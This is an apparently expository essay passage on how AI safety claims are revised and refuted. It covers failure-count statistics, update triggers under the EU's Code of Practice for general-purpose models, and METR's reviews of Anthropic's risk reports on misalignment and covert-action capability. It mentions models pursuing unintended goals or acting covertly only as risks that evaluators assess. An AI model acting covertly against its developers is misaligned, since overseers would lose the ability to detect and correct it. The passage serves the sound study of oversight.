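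Revising a safety claim also makes errors in it harder to prove, because each new claim restarts the failure count. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.4 per million conversations, twice the claimed limit. The developer could agree in advance that 11 or more failures in a quarter with 30 million conversations would refute the claim. A rate of exactly 0.2 would produce that many failures only about 4% of the time, while the true rate would do so 65% of the time. If the developer instead issues a new claim each month, the threshold must be six failures in a month to keep a similar risk of false refutation over the quarter. The chance of refuting at least one of the three claims is then 52%.

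The remedy is to set the triggers and the test for refutation in advance, and to keep counting failures across versions as long as the limit and the definition of failure stay the same. A revision then applies only to future use and doesn't change the verdict on the old claim. This answers most of the objection, but a developer can still choose triggers that almost never go off, or conditions so narrow that every failure falls outside them. Outside reviewers should therefore see the triggers before the claim takes effect. The developer should also publish what share of the year's use met the conditions, because a claim that applied to only a tenth of conversations is weak evidence about the service as a whole.

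A more practical objection is the amount of work involved. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, and the one for August 2026 was 186 pages long. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. If a developer tracked ten independent indicators and each gave a false alarm once every four years, it would face a false alarm about every five months.

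Most alarms don't require a new safety case. The team can first check whether the change is real, then revise only the part of the argument that depends on it. In the misuse case, a rise in attempts changes the uplift estimate but not the evidence about how hard the safeguards are to break. Limiting revisions in this way makes frequent updates practical for a large developer, though a small company may do better to restrict its service to uses that change slowly.

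### Updates under the EU's code of practice

The European Union already asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to revise their risk assessments. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions that would make this explanation invalid.

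The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. Such grounds include one of the named conditions coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities, in how people use it or in the systems that contain it, and serious incidents or near misses. If the developer is planning the change, it has to update the report before making it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise describes a full risk process before any significant model update.

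A material change in use therefore requires an updated report even when the weights stay the same. But the code sets no figure for "material", so the developer decides whether a doubling of medical questions qualifies. The code also requires an update every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. If a fixed model's users change slowly, neither rule might require an update, because no single month brings a material change and the six-month rule doesn't apply. A developer could close this gap by stating in its first report a numerical limit on the mix of uses.

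Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the code has been final since July 10, 2025, and that signing it is voluntary. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding whether or not they sign. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026.

### A low-risk judgment that can expire

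*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability safety cases, in which the model lacks the skills to cause a given harm, from those in which safeguards control a model that has the skills. The misuse case above relies on safeguards because its assistant would be dangerous without them. An inability case is simpler, but it no longer holds once the model or its successor gains the missing skills.

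Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) partly on its first claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report lists as a limitation that these abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's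 internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

The judgment can remain true of the July models but be a poor guide to the next ones. METR has written such limits into earlier reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier Anthropic assessment did cover future models, but only within a specified scope.

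Capability has also been growing faster, so more can now change before a safety claim reaches a fixed expiry date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a claim renewed every six months would need renewal roughly every three to cover the same amount of measured progress.

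An expiry condition based on capability would adjust automatically, for example by ending the claim as soon as any internal model passes a set score on tests of covert action. This works only while the tests can still measure improvement. The blogger notes in commentary on the August report that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, with models already scoring near the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

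Outsiders can't fully check how close the newer models are to such limits, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the speed of the company's research. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others go faster. Once limited capability no longer supports the low rating, the rating will have to rest on the safeguards and alignment evidence, which Jurkovic and colleagues found to be the least convincing parts of the argument.
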